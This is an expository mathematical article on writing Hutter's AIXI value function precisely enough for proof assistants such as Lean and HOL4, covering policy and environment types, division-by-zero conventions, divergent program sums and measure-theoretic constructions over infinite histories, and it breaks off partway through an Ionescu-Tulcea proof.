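# Defining AIXI's value function exactly enough for a proof assistant

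## AIXI's definition and what a proof assistant asks of it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over every environment a computer program could simulate, with more weight on environments that shorter programs can simulate. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for this weighted average of environments. No computer can run AIXI because no program can compute the average. Researchers prove theorems about AIXI and use it as an ideal to compare real agents with.

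Hutter's definition of AIXI fits on one line. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote that this line "completely and uniquely" determines what the agent does once a few ingredients are fixed. One way to test that claim is to write the line in a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs down to the axioms of logic. The claim nearly holds for an agent with a finite lifetime, but the line needs some corrections, and it leaves out much more of what is needed to define an agent with an infinite lifetime.

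### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an *action* $a_k$, such as a chess move. The environment then returns a *percept* $e_k$, consisting of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare. In Hutter's chess example, the agent gets $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and 0 at all other times. The *history* up to time $t$ is the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$, and the history before the first cycle is empty.

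A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for each finite history. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write it as a function $\pi:(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of percepts, and the star denotes finite sequences of any length. Other authors let the policy return a probability distribution over actions, so that the agent can choose actions at random.

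An *environment* is a rule $\nu$ that gives the probability of each percept sequence for each action sequence. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ means the probability that the agent receives percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ when it takes actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$. Actions come after the double bar because they are inputs, and $\nu$ assigns them no probability. With two actions and a single cycle, $\nu(e_1\|a_1)$ sums to 1 over the percepts for each action, and therefore to 2 over all action–percept pairs. It is therefore a mistake to treat $\nu$ as an ordinary distribution over histories. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same warning about AIXI's own belief, which does not satisfy the rules for a distribution at the action positions.

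Environments must also be *chronological*, meaning that the percepts up to time $t$ may not depend on actions after $t$. Otherwise $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ would not be well defined, since the probability of the first $t$ percepts could depend on actions the agent has not yet taken.

### The equation

For an agent that lives for $m$ cycles, Hutter's line reads:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

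The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. Each program $q$ is a string of bits with length $\ell(q)$. The innermost sum is over all programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program adds about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. This weighting gives AIXI its preference for simple explanations.

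The condition under the sum also accounts for learning. Its first $k-1$ actions and percepts have already happened, so a program that would have printed something else at any of those cycles fails the condition, and its weight drops out. The formula does not explicitly condition on the past. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that this is unnecessary because conditioning would divide the value of every candidate action by the same number, the total weight of the programs that fit the past, and so could not change which action is best.

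The square bracket holds the rewards from cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's life. It omits earlier rewards because the agent can no longer change them. In front of the bracket, maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts in chronological order. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts so far. The outermost operator is an arg max because the result should be an action, not a number.

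The notation is slightly confusing when read literally because it uses $a_k$ in two ways. On the left, $a_k$ is the action the agent takes, while under the arg max it ranges over all the candidate actions. Hutter's 2007 exposition distinguishes the two by putting a dot over the symbols for everything that has actually happened.

### Why the order of max and sum matters

As an example, an agent acts for two cycles and has two actions, L and R. The first time the agent takes L, it gets a reward of 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2, and L gives the same reward if taken again. R always gives a reward of 0.4.

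| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| L, then L | 1.0 |
| L, then R | 0.9 |
| R, then L | 0.9 |
| R, then R | 0.8 |
| L, then L again if it paid 1, otherwise R | 1.2 |

The best fixed pair of actions is (L, L), which yields 2 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1. An agent that sees the first percept before choosing its second action does better. It collects 2 half the time and 0 followed by 0.4 the other half, for an average of 1.2.

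In symbols, the fixed pairs correspond to $\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_1}\sum_{e_2}$ and the adaptive plan to $\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}$. Moving the maxima too far inward instead makes the value too high. Suppose the coin fell before the first cycle, so that there are two deterministic environments, one in which L always gives reward 1 and one in which it never does. (Hutter treats all randomness this way, as a mixture of deterministic programs.) An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would earn 2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, or 1.4 on average. That average is the value of $\sum_q\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}$, and no agent that has to learn from percepts can reach it.

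The last plan in the table is a policy as defined above, a function from histories to actions. A single maximum in front therefore also gives 1.2 if it is taken over policies instead of lists of actions. Hutter states as a theorem that the two forms pick the same actions in general when the lifetime is finite.

### What a proof assistant requires

The main proof assistants, Lean, Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL4, differ in their foundations. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean is based on dependent type theory, a logic in which types can depend on values (such as "lists of length $n$"), and it constructs explicit proofs that a small trusted kernel checks. Isabelle/HOL is based on higher-order logic. These differences matter less for AIXI's definition than what the systems have in common.

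Every expression has a type, and the two sides of a definition must have the same one. Published versions of AIXI do not always pass. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes

$$\text{AIXI}(h):=\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi(h),$$

where $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ after history $h$. The left side should be what the agent does at $h$. The right side is an entire policy. Any reader will silently add "and then apply that policy to $h$", but a proof assistant stops at the mismatch. Hutter's 2007 exposition uses $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts in its definition of an agent, and some pages later has the input $y_k$ come from a video camera. Hutter's one-line equation has a mismatch of its own, under the innermost sum: a Turing machine prints bits, while the percepts on the other side of the equals sign contain real numbers.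 The repair is easy (a finite set of rewards and a code for them), but someone has to write it down.

Nor will a proof assistant accept three dots. Someone must supply the recursion that the dots abbreviate, and here Hutter did so in 2007. Let $V_k(h)$ be the best expected total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$ after a history $h$ of $k-1$ cycles. Then

$$V_{m+1}(h)=0,\qquad V_k(h)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\nu(e\mid ha)\,\big[\,r(e)+V_{k+1}(hae)\,\big].$$

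Here $r(e)$ is the reward inside percept $e$, and $\nu(e\mid ha)$ is the probability that $e$ comes next. Unfolding the second equation until the first applies gives the dotted line, as long as the probabilities of the next percept always add to 1. In the example, $V_2$ is 1 after L has given reward 1, 0.4 after L has given reward 0, and 0.5 after R. So $V_1$ is the larger of $\tfrac12(1+1)+\tfrac12(0+0.4)=1.2$ for L and $0.4+0.5=0.9$ for R.

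The recursion computes the probability of the next percept by dividing the probability of the longer percept sequence by that of the shorter one, which may be zero. In these systems a function must return a value for every argument of its type, so $x/0$ needs a value. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) describes the usual answer, which is to set $x/0=0$. Laws such as $(x+y)/z=x/z+y/z$ then hold without conditions, while $x/x=1$ still needs $x\neq0$. The convention cannot produce a contradiction, since it only defines a slightly unusual operation that is also called division.

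Division could instead take a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not zero, an idea Paulson traces to AUTOMATH, an early system by N. G. de Bruijn. Or it could return an *option*, which is either "some number" or "none". In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Kenny Lau wrote out the option version and added "but please don't do it in mathlib", referring to Lean's main library of mathematics. The usual convention requires more care from people reading the theorems. In December 2025, a user complained that readers can no longer infer from a formula for an integral that the integral exists. Jireh Loreaux of the Lean community conceded the risk of misreading but said the convenience was worth it, since the proofs stay valid either way.

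In the two-step example, R never gives reward 1, so the history "R, then reward 1" has probability zero, and the chance of any next percept after it is $0/0$. The convention $x/0=0$ makes every term in the sum zero, so both actions tie with value 0. This doesn't hurt the agent, since it never reaches that history. But Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal only if it attains the best value after *every* history, and readers of the formal theorem need to know that the convention lets every policy meet this requirement on impossible histories.

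Programs that never finish raise the same issue, because $U(q,a_1..a_m)$ may have no value. When Catt and Michael Norrish formalised Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) in HOL4, they handled this with an option type, using "none" for a computation that does not end.

Limits and infinite sums are the most error-prone case. Paulson explains that Isabelle's library treats convergence as a relation, "the sequence converges to $a$", and that the expression $\lim$ stands for an arbitrary, unknown number when there is no limit. One can always write the expression, but nothing useful follows about it until one proves convergence. Lean's library instead defines the value as 0, both for an infinite sum of real numbers that does not converge and for the integral of a function that is not integrable. Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out in the Lean community's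 *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023) that this simplifies some theorems, such as the change-of-variables formula, which needs no assumption of integrability because both sides are 0 when the integral does not exist.

AIXI's innermost sum runs over infinitely many programs and can diverge. Suppose $U$ reads ten bits of $q$ and then prints all $m$ percepts without reading further. Every longer string that begins with those ten bits prints the same percepts. The $2^n$ such strings with $n$ extra bits each have weight $2^{-(10+n)}$, so they add $2^{-10}$ for every $n$, and the sum is infinite. Lean would accept a literal transcription over the real numbers without an error message. However, the resulting definition would assign every history the weight 0, so all actions would tie and every policy would count as optimal.

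Hutter certainly did not intend this. In the 2007 account of sequence prediction, the corresponding sum runs over "minimal" programs only, which leaves out the idle extensions. Another remedy is to require that no program be the beginning of another. The total weight is then at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, which Catt and Norrish proved in HOL4. The one-line definition does not state this restriction, so the words "any reasonable $U$" have to imply it.

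### Why the details matter

Results about idealised agents rest on this definition, and some of them change with its details. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes AIXI as the maximum of a formal scale of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score. An agent's score is its expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the score depends entirely on the choice of weights, and that an unlucky choice makes AIXI behave very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one such failure, in which the wrong weights make AIXI follow a given policy forever, even a poor one, provided that policy earns a little reward.

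Leike also showed that in the class of all computable environments *every* policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had counted this property among AIXI's merits. The original proof was correct, but the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy, and this became clear only once someone had specified the class of environments exactly.

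Other results depend on how the value function is defined. Leike and Hutter found that two seemingly interchangeable standard ways to write it give different answers about whether a program can even approximate a nearly optimal agent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced rewards with a general utility function, and first had to decide what value to assign to a history that breaks off. The Alignment Forum sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes to turn informal complaints about AIXI's limits into theorems, which makes the exact definition even more important.

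Catt and Norrish said they eventually want to formalise theorems about agents such as AIXI. Their roughly 5,800 lines of HOL4 cover program length and its inequalities, but not policies, environments or values.

### What the equation leaves open

Hutter's equation and the few sentences around it contain these phrases, each of which needs a decision before a proof assistant can take it in as Hutter meant it:

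- "based on past perceptions". Does a policy take only the percepts, or the whole history including the agent's own actions?
- "all possible environments". Is an environment a program, or an assignment of probabilities, and where does the chronological condition go?
- "expected reward". An expectation needs a probability distribution over some set of outcomes. Which set is it when the interaction never ends?
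- "any large finite lifetime". If there is no last cycle, what keeps the total reward finite?
- $U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m$. Some programs print a few percepts and then fall silent, so the probabilities add up to less than 1 (a *semimeasure*). Do the rewards before the silence count?
- The dots. The recursion starts from $V_{m+1}=0$. Where does it start without an $m$?
- "argmax". Is there always a best action, and which one does the agent take when two tie?
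- "any finite action and perception space". What else does the definition need if a reward can be any real number between 0 and 1?
- "any reasonable $U$". Which machines qualify, and how much of the agent's behaviour depends on the choice?

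## Policies and environments as functions of the whole history

Leike and Hutter define a policy on the whole history, which includes the agent's own actions, whereas Hutter's phrase "based on past perceptions" suggests that the agent decides from its percepts alone. The difference matters because the definition of an optimal policy also covers histories in which the agent didn't follow its policy. An agent with a fixed rule can work out its past actions from its percepts only if it followed that rule.

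### What a policy takes as input

A percept-only policy is a function $p:\mathcal{E}^*\to\mathcal{A}$, and a full-history policy is a function $\pi:(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\mathcal{A}$. Any $p$ gives a full-history policy that ignores the actions, defined by $\pi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t):=p(e_1\ldots e_t)$. Conversely, any $\pi$ gives a percept-only policy, defined by $p(e_1\ldots e_t):=\pi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)$, where the actions are recomputed one at a time as $a_1:=\pi(\epsilon)$, $a_2:=\pi(a_1e_1)$, and so on, and $\epsilon$ is the empty history.

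Converting a percept-only policy $p$ to a full-history policy and back returns $p$. Converting a full-history policy $\pi$ to a percept-only policy discards what $\pi$ would do after any history containing an action $\pi$ doesn't prescribe. Converting back therefore returns a policy that agrees with $\pi$ only on the remaining histories, which Leike calls *consistent* with $\pi$.

In the two-cycle example with actions L and R, the percepts are the rewards 0, 0.4 and 1. A percept-only policy specifies four decisions, one at the start and one after each reward, so there are $2^4=16$ such policies. A full-history policy specifies seven, one at the start and one after each of the six formally possible one-cycle histories, so there are $2^7=128$. Each percept-only policy corresponds to eight full-history policies, which differ only in what the agent would do if it had taken the other first action.

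All eight earn the same reward from the start. The difference can still matter in another environment, which gives a reward of 0 in the first cycle, then 1 if the agent repeats its first action and 0 if it switches. The full-history policy "start with L, then repeat the last action" gets the best possible value after both "L, reward 0" and "R, reward 0". A percept-only policy takes the same action $p(0)$ after both histories, so it is wrong after one of them. An optimal policy has to be right after both, so no percept-only policy is optimal here. The theorem that an optimal policy always exists therefore requires policies defined on full histories. Leike and Hutter cite this theorem, which assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a summable discount, from a 2014 work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter.

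Leike and Hutter's definition of the value sets $a_i:=\pi(e_{<i})$, where $e_{<i}$ stands for the percepts before cycle $i$. This is a type error, since $\pi$ also takes past actions as input. One can take those actions from the given history or recompute them from $\pi$. After "R, reward 0", the policy "start with L, then repeat the previous action" takes R on the first reading and earns 1. On the second reading, the recomputed past action is L, so the policy takes L again and earns 0. Leike and Hutter clearly mean the first reading, because they define the value of an action $a$ at a history $h$ by changing $\pi$ only at $h$, which makes sense only if $\pi$ is a function of the whole history.

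Percept-only policies are sufficient under a weaker definition of optimality. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines an optimal policy as one with the highest value from the start, and notes that such a policy need not follow the arg max at histories it never produces. Leike observes that it still takes optimal actions at every history it can reach.

The third type returns a distribution over actions, written $\pi(\cdot\mid h)$. Deterministic policies are the special case that puts probability 1 on one action. A random policy can't in general be converted to a deterministic one with the same behaviour, but allowing randomness doesn't raise the best attainable value, because some deterministic policy is always optimal under the conditions above. For random policies, past actions matter even at histories the agent does reach. If the agent tosses a coin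 to choose its first action in the environment that rewards repetition, it needs to know which action it took in order to repeat it. It earns 1 if it has the full history, but only 1/2 in expectation if it has percepts alone.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* also uses a sequence form for policies, $\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$, the probability of a whole list of actions given the percepts. For a deterministic policy, this is 1 if the policy prescribes every action in the list and 0 otherwise. To recover the next action, we divide by the probability of the earlier actions, which is zero at exactly those histories where the percept-only policy also specifies no action.

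### Two ways to write an environment

Environments have the same two forms. Leike's thesis starts with the one-step probability $\nu(e\mid ha)$ of percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. Hutter's form is $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the probability of a whole percept sequence.

The one-step form is chronological automatically, since it has no argument through which a later action could enter. In the sequence form, someone has to state the condition. Leike and Hutter let $\nu$ take an infinite sequence of actions and require that the probability of the first $t$ percepts be the same for any two action sequences that agree up to time $t$. Wyeth and Hutter give $\nu$ only as many actions as percepts and require

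$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\sum_{e_{t+1}\in\mathcal{E}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})\qquad\text{for every }a_{t+1}.$$

For an environment that loses no probability, the two sides are equal. Requiring the inequality for every $a_{t+1}$ prevents percepts from depending on future actions. Suppose the first percept were always a copy of the second action. Then the inequality with $a_2=\text{L}$ gives $\nu(\text{L}\,\|\,a_1)\ge1$, and with $a_2=\text{R}$ it gives $\nu(\text{R}\,\|\,a_1)\ge1$. The probabilities of the first percept would add up to at least 2, but the inequality at $t=0$ allows at most 1.

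Leike gives the translation between the two forms. With $h_{<k}$ for the history before cycle $k$,

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),\qquad \nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

The product is always defined. It also satisfies the chronological condition, because summing over the last percept replaces the last factor with 1 (or less, for a semimeasure) and leaves the other factors unchanged. The quotient is defined unless its denominator is zero.

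Dividing the sequence form to get the one-step form, then multiplying back, returns the original whatever value one gives to $0/0$, because both the product and the original are zero from the first impossible percept onward. The one exception is when the empty sequence has a probability below 1, as Leike and Hutter allow. The round trip then multiplies everything by a constant, which has no effect on the choice of action. A round trip that starts from the one-step form, however, loses information. Two environments that differ only in what would happen after "R, reward 1" have the same $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$, because R never gives reward 1.

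The two forms also differ in computability. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with guesses that never decrease. The sequence form is a product of one-step probabilities, and products of such guesses also never decrease. A one-step probability is a quotient of sequence values, and a rising guess for the denominator lowers the quotient, so the guesses for it may rise or fall. Leike notes that lower semicomputable one-step probabilities give a lower semicomputable sequence form, but that the converse fails. AIXI's mixture includes the environments whose *sequence* form is lower semicomputable, so a formaliser who chooses the one-step type for convenience and requires the one-step probabilities to be lower semicomputable defines a smaller class of environments.

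### Values after an impossible history

Anyone who starts from the sequence form needs a convention for $0/0$. The table shows the results of three conventions, the second in two versions, for the history "R, reward 1" in the two-cycle example, with one cycle left.

| Convention | Next percept | Value of L and of R | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | every reward has probability 0 | 0 and 0 | either |
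| Arbitrary distribution: uniform | each reward has probability 1/3 | 0.47 and 0.47 | either |
| Arbitrary distribution: L pays 1, R pays 0.4 | certain | 1 and 0.4 | L |
| Restricted domain | undefined | none | no requirement |

These choices affect statements about *every* history, but they make no difference on histories that can occur, because the recursion gives impossible percepts zero weight. In the third row, a policy counts as optimal only if it takes L after "R, reward 1", even though $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ gives no reason to prefer L.

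Restricting the domain is the most faithful option but the most awkward in practice, because the set of permitted histories then depends on the environment. Comparing two environments at the same history requires a proof that the history is possible in both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* restricts the environments instead and divides only when $\nu$ is positive everywhere. AIXI's belief $\xi$ is positive everywhere if the set of percepts is finite, because one of the environments in the mixture picks each percept uniformly at random. That environment gives every sequence of $t$ percepts the probability $|\mathcal{E}|^{-t}$, and $\xi$ is at least that number times the environment's weight. Many environments in the mixture assign zero to some histories, but they contribute nothing to the value under $\xi$ at those histories. Leike's formula averages the environments' values with weights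 proportional to $w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$, where $w_\nu$ is the initial weight.

A more serious problem arises when one divides by the wrong probability. A policy and an environment together determine a distribution over histories,

$$\nu^\pi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

and Leike defines the value of $\pi$ at $h$ as expected reward under $\nu^\pi$, conditional on $h$. In the example, "R, reward 0.4" has probability 1 under $\nu$, where the action R is an input. Under $\nu^\pi$ it has probability 0 if $\pi$ starts with L. With the convention $x/0=0$, such a policy has value 0 after "R, reward 0.4", while a policy that starts with R can get 0.5 there. So no policy that starts with L is optimal at every history. A policy that ever starts with R isn't optimal either, since only L achieves the best value of 1.2 from the start. A literal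 transcription would leave this small environment with no optimal policy at all.

Leike's text also solves this problem with a recursion that computes the value from one-step probabilities and never divides by the probability of the agent's own actions. This is a good reason to define an environment by its one-step probabilities and derive $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ from them.

### Why $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ is not a joint distribution

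Hutter called these functions "conditional" semimeasures. Leike renamed them "contextual" because they don't specify conditional probabilities. The adaptive plan from the two-cycle example shows that the double bar is not a conditioning bar. The agent takes L, then takes L again if the first reward is 1 and R otherwise. Given that the agent took L twice, the first reward was certainly 1, because under the joint distribution the second action is evidence about the first percept. But $\nu$ takes actions only as inputs, so the environment's probability for that reward is still $\nu(1\,\|\,\text{L})=1/2$.

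Getting a joint distribution requires adding a policy, as in $\nu^\pi$. For example, dividing $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ by $|\mathcal{A}|^t$ gives the joint distribution for an agent that acts uniformly at random. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* uses this choice to turn an environment into an ordinary semimeasure, and notes that any other distribution over actions would also work.

The choice matters once a belief averages over joint distributions. For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and action L gives reward 1 under the first and 0 under the second. If their joint distributions assign L probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, taking L raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 before any percept arrives. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* studies an agent with such a belief, "joint AIXI", in an environment that returns each action as the percept.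 For some sequence of actions, the probability that this belief assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero, whereas AIXI's $\xi$ always assigns them at least a fixed positive probability.

### The structures in Lean Machine Learning

Lean Machine Learning, a library of formal definitions and theorems about learning algorithms, already contains types very close to the ones AIXI needs. The library now includes the framework that Degenne and Rauber built in *Bandit algorithms in Lean* for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. The library's *Defining an Algorithm* describes two structures, `Algorithm` for the agent and `Environment` for the environment, each with one type parameter for actions and another for feedback. For AIXI, the feedback would be the whole percept, and a separate function would extract the reward.

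| Structure | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `Algorithm` | `p0` | a measure on actions, for the first action |
| | `hp0` | a proof that `p0` has total mass 1 |
| | `policy` | for each $n$, a kernel from $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^{n+1}$ to $\mathcal{A}$ |
| | `h_policy` | a proof that each of these kernels is Markov |
| `Environment` | `ν0` | a kernel from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{E}$, for the first percept |
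| | `hp0` | a proof that `ν0` is Markov |
| | `feedback` | for each $n$, a kernel from $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^{n+1}\times\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{E}$ |
| | `h_feedback` | a proof that each of these kernels is Markov |

*Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) defines a *kernel* as a function that assigns to each point of one space a measure on another, such that the measure of any fixed measurable set is a measurable function of the point. When both spaces are finite, every function from the first space to finite measures on the second is a kernel. A kernel is *Markov* if every measure it assigns has total mass 1.

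So `policy` is the random full-history policy, with a separate component for each history length. The library counts time from zero, so a history through time $n$ contains $n+1$ pairs of action and feedback. These histories are never empty, so the first action needs its own field. The function `detAlgorithm` builds a deterministic policy from a first action and a measurable rule for the next action, putting probability 1 on each choice.

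The field `feedback` is the one-step form of an environment. It needs no chronological condition and no division, because a kernel has a value at every history, including impossible ones. Because its input is a history paired with an action, it can also serve as the second kernel in what Degenne calls the composition-product, which draws an action from the first kernel and then a percept from a second kernel that receives both the history and the action. LeanBandits, the documentation of the bandit code, uses this pattern for `stepKernel`, which gives the joint distribution of the next action and percept. It also includes a theorem that discarding the percept from `stepKernel` gives back `policy`.

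Impossible histories cause a problem again when one reasons from trajectories to kernels. The LeanBandits theorem that the next percept has the distribution given by `feedback` holds *almost everywhere*, which permits exceptions on a set of histories of total probability zero. *Deterministic algorithms*, another page of the library's documentation, likewise states that the agent's action equals the prescribed one almost everywhere. Such statements are not enough to derive a value at every history. The library also has a kernel, `traj`, that starts from any given finite history and returns a distribution over its infinite continuations. A value function built on `traj` would avoid the problem of conditioning on $\nu^\pi$. This is only a possibility so far, since Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* schedules Markov decision processes and value iteration for the project's second year.

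Another Lean development drops the function values from the history, for the same kind of reason that percept-only policies can drop the actions. In *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (2025), an algorithm searches for the best point of a function $f$ and picks each new point using all earlier points and their values. Because $f$ is deterministic, the points determine the values once $f$ is fixed, so the kernels can take the points alone. AIXI's environments may be random, so its histories must keep the percepts.

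The library's types allow any dependence on the past, but the Markov fields are too strict for AIXI. Suppose that after some history a program prints another percept with probability 0.9 and otherwise prints nothing more. The measure on the next percept then has total mass 0.9 rather than 1, so `h_feedback` cannot be proved. Mathlib has a weaker class, *finite* kernels, whose total masses need only a common finite bound, and this environment belongs to it. But *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) assumes Markov kernels in its version of the theorem that turns one-step kernels into a distribution over infinite histories. The mixture $\xi$ loses probability too, so AIXI's own belief is not an `Environment` in the library's sense. The standard repair, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses for distributions in general, is to add a symbol $\bot$ that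 receives the missing probability. The completed environment satisfies `h_feedback`, but its definition must also assign a reward to $\bot$.

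## A probability distribution over infinite histories

The probability $\nu^\pi(h)$ of a finite history $h$ under a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the product of the one-step probabilities. An agent that never stops produces an infinite history, and its expected reward is an average over all the infinite histories it might produce. Defining this average from the probabilities of finite histories requires a further argument.

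Consider an environment that ignores the agent and gives a reward of 1 or 0 in each cycle, each with probability 1/2. The first $t$ rewards of any particular infinite sequence have probability $2^{-t}$, so the whole sequence has probability 0. One therefore can't find the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of the infinite sequences in it.

The finite probabilities still determine the probability of some events. If no reward of 1 ever arrives, then none arrives in the first $t$ cycles, which has probability $2^{-t}$. This holds for every $t$, so the probability that no reward of 1 ever arrives must be 0. The finite probabilities don't determine the probability that infinitely many rewards of 1 arrive, because that event can still occur or fail whatever happens in the first $t$ cycles. Any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with the rule that the probabilities of two disjoint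 events add up.

A stronger rule, *countable additivity*, does give an answer. It requires the probability of the union of an infinite list of disjoint events to equal the sum of their probabilities. If only finitely many rewards of 1 arrive, then either none arrives or there is a last one, at some time $t$. Each of these cases has probability 0, because each requires an endless run of zeros. By countable additivity, their union also has probability 0, so infinitely many rewards of 1 arrive with probability 1. This argument requires a proof that a countably additive assignment with the right probabilities for finite histories exists.

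### Cylinder sets and Carathéodory's theorem

The *cylinder set* $[h]$ is the set of all infinite histories that begin with the finite history $h$. Its probability should be $\nu^\pi(h)$. When the sets of actions and percepts are finite, any event that depends only on the first $t$ cycles is a finite union of disjoint cylinder sets, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

This sum must not depend on how one cuts the event into cylinders. For example, $[h]$ is also the union of the longer cylinders $[hae]$, one for each action $a$ and percept $e$. Their probabilities add up to

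$$\nu^\pi(h)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha),$$

which equals $\nu^\pi(h)$ if both sums are 1. An environment that loses probability fails this check.

A *sigma-algebra* is a collection of sets that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. The sigma-algebra *generated* by the cylinder sets is the smallest one that contains them all. It includes the event that infinitely many rewards equal 1, $\bigcap_{n}\bigcup_{t\ge n}\{r_t=1\}$, because each set $\{r_t=1\}$ is a finite union of cylinders and the formula combines these sets using only countable unions and intersections.

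Carathéodory's extension theorem extends the probabilities from the cylinders to the whole sigma-algebra they generate. The *outer measure* $\mu^*(S)$ of a set $S$ is the infimum of the total probability of the cylinders in a cover, taken over all covers of $S$ by countably many cylinders. A set $A$ is *Carathéodory measurable* if $\mu^*(S)=\mu^*(S\cap A)+\mu^*(S\setminus A)$ for every set $S$. According to Mathlib's *Carathéodory's extension theorem*, every set in the generated sigma-algebra is measurable in this sense, and the outer measure agrees with the original probabilities on the cylinders.

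Mathlib's version requires the original sets to form a *semiring*, meaning the intersection of two members is a member and their difference is a finite disjoint union of members. The cylinder sets and the empty set form a semiring if there are finitely many actions and percepts. Two cylinders are either nested or disjoint, and removing $[hae]$ from $[h]$ leaves the other cylinders that extend $h$ by one cycle.

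The theorem also assumes that the probability of a countable union is at most the sum of the probabilities. In *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, Etienne Marion reduces this assumption to a simpler one, that the probabilities of events $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\ldots$ tend to 0 whenever each event depends on finitely many cycles and no infinite history belongs to all of them.

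### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Ionescu Tulcea proved in 1950 that this condition holds whenever the probabilities come from step-by-step rules. Let $X_0,X_1,\ldots$ be measurable spaces, and for each $n$ let $\kappa_n$ be a Markov kernel from $X_0\times\cdots\times X_n$ to $X_{n+1}$. Then exactly one Markov kernel from $X_0$ to the infinite product $X_1\times X_2\times\cdots$ gives the first $n$ steps the distribution $\kappa_0\otimes\cdots\otimes\kappa_{n-1}$ for every $n$, where $\otimes$ is the composition-product of kernels. For AIXI, every $X_n$ is $\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}$, and $\kappa_n$ draws an action from the policy and then a percept from the environment.

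Let $P_h(A)$ be the probability of $A$ when the agent and environment continue interacting from history $h$, where $A$ depends on finitely many cycles. Suppose the probabilities of the shrinking events $A_n$ do not tend to 0. Since they never increase, they all stay above some $\delta>0$. The proof then constructs an infinite history that belongs to every $A_n$.

1. Split the probability of $A_n$ by what happens in the first cycle:
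$$P_\epsilon(A_n)=\sum_{a,e}\pi(a\mid\epsilon)\,\nu(e\mid a)\,P_{ae}(A_n).$$
2. For each pair $ae$, the number $P_{ae}(A_n)$ can only fall as $n$ grows, so it has a limit $g(ae)$. The weighted average of these limits is the limit of $P_\epsilon(A_n)$, which is at least $\delta$.
3. The weights add up to 1, so at least one pair has $g(ae)\ge\delta$. Call it $a_1e_1$. After this first cycle, every $A_n$ still has probability at least $\delta$.
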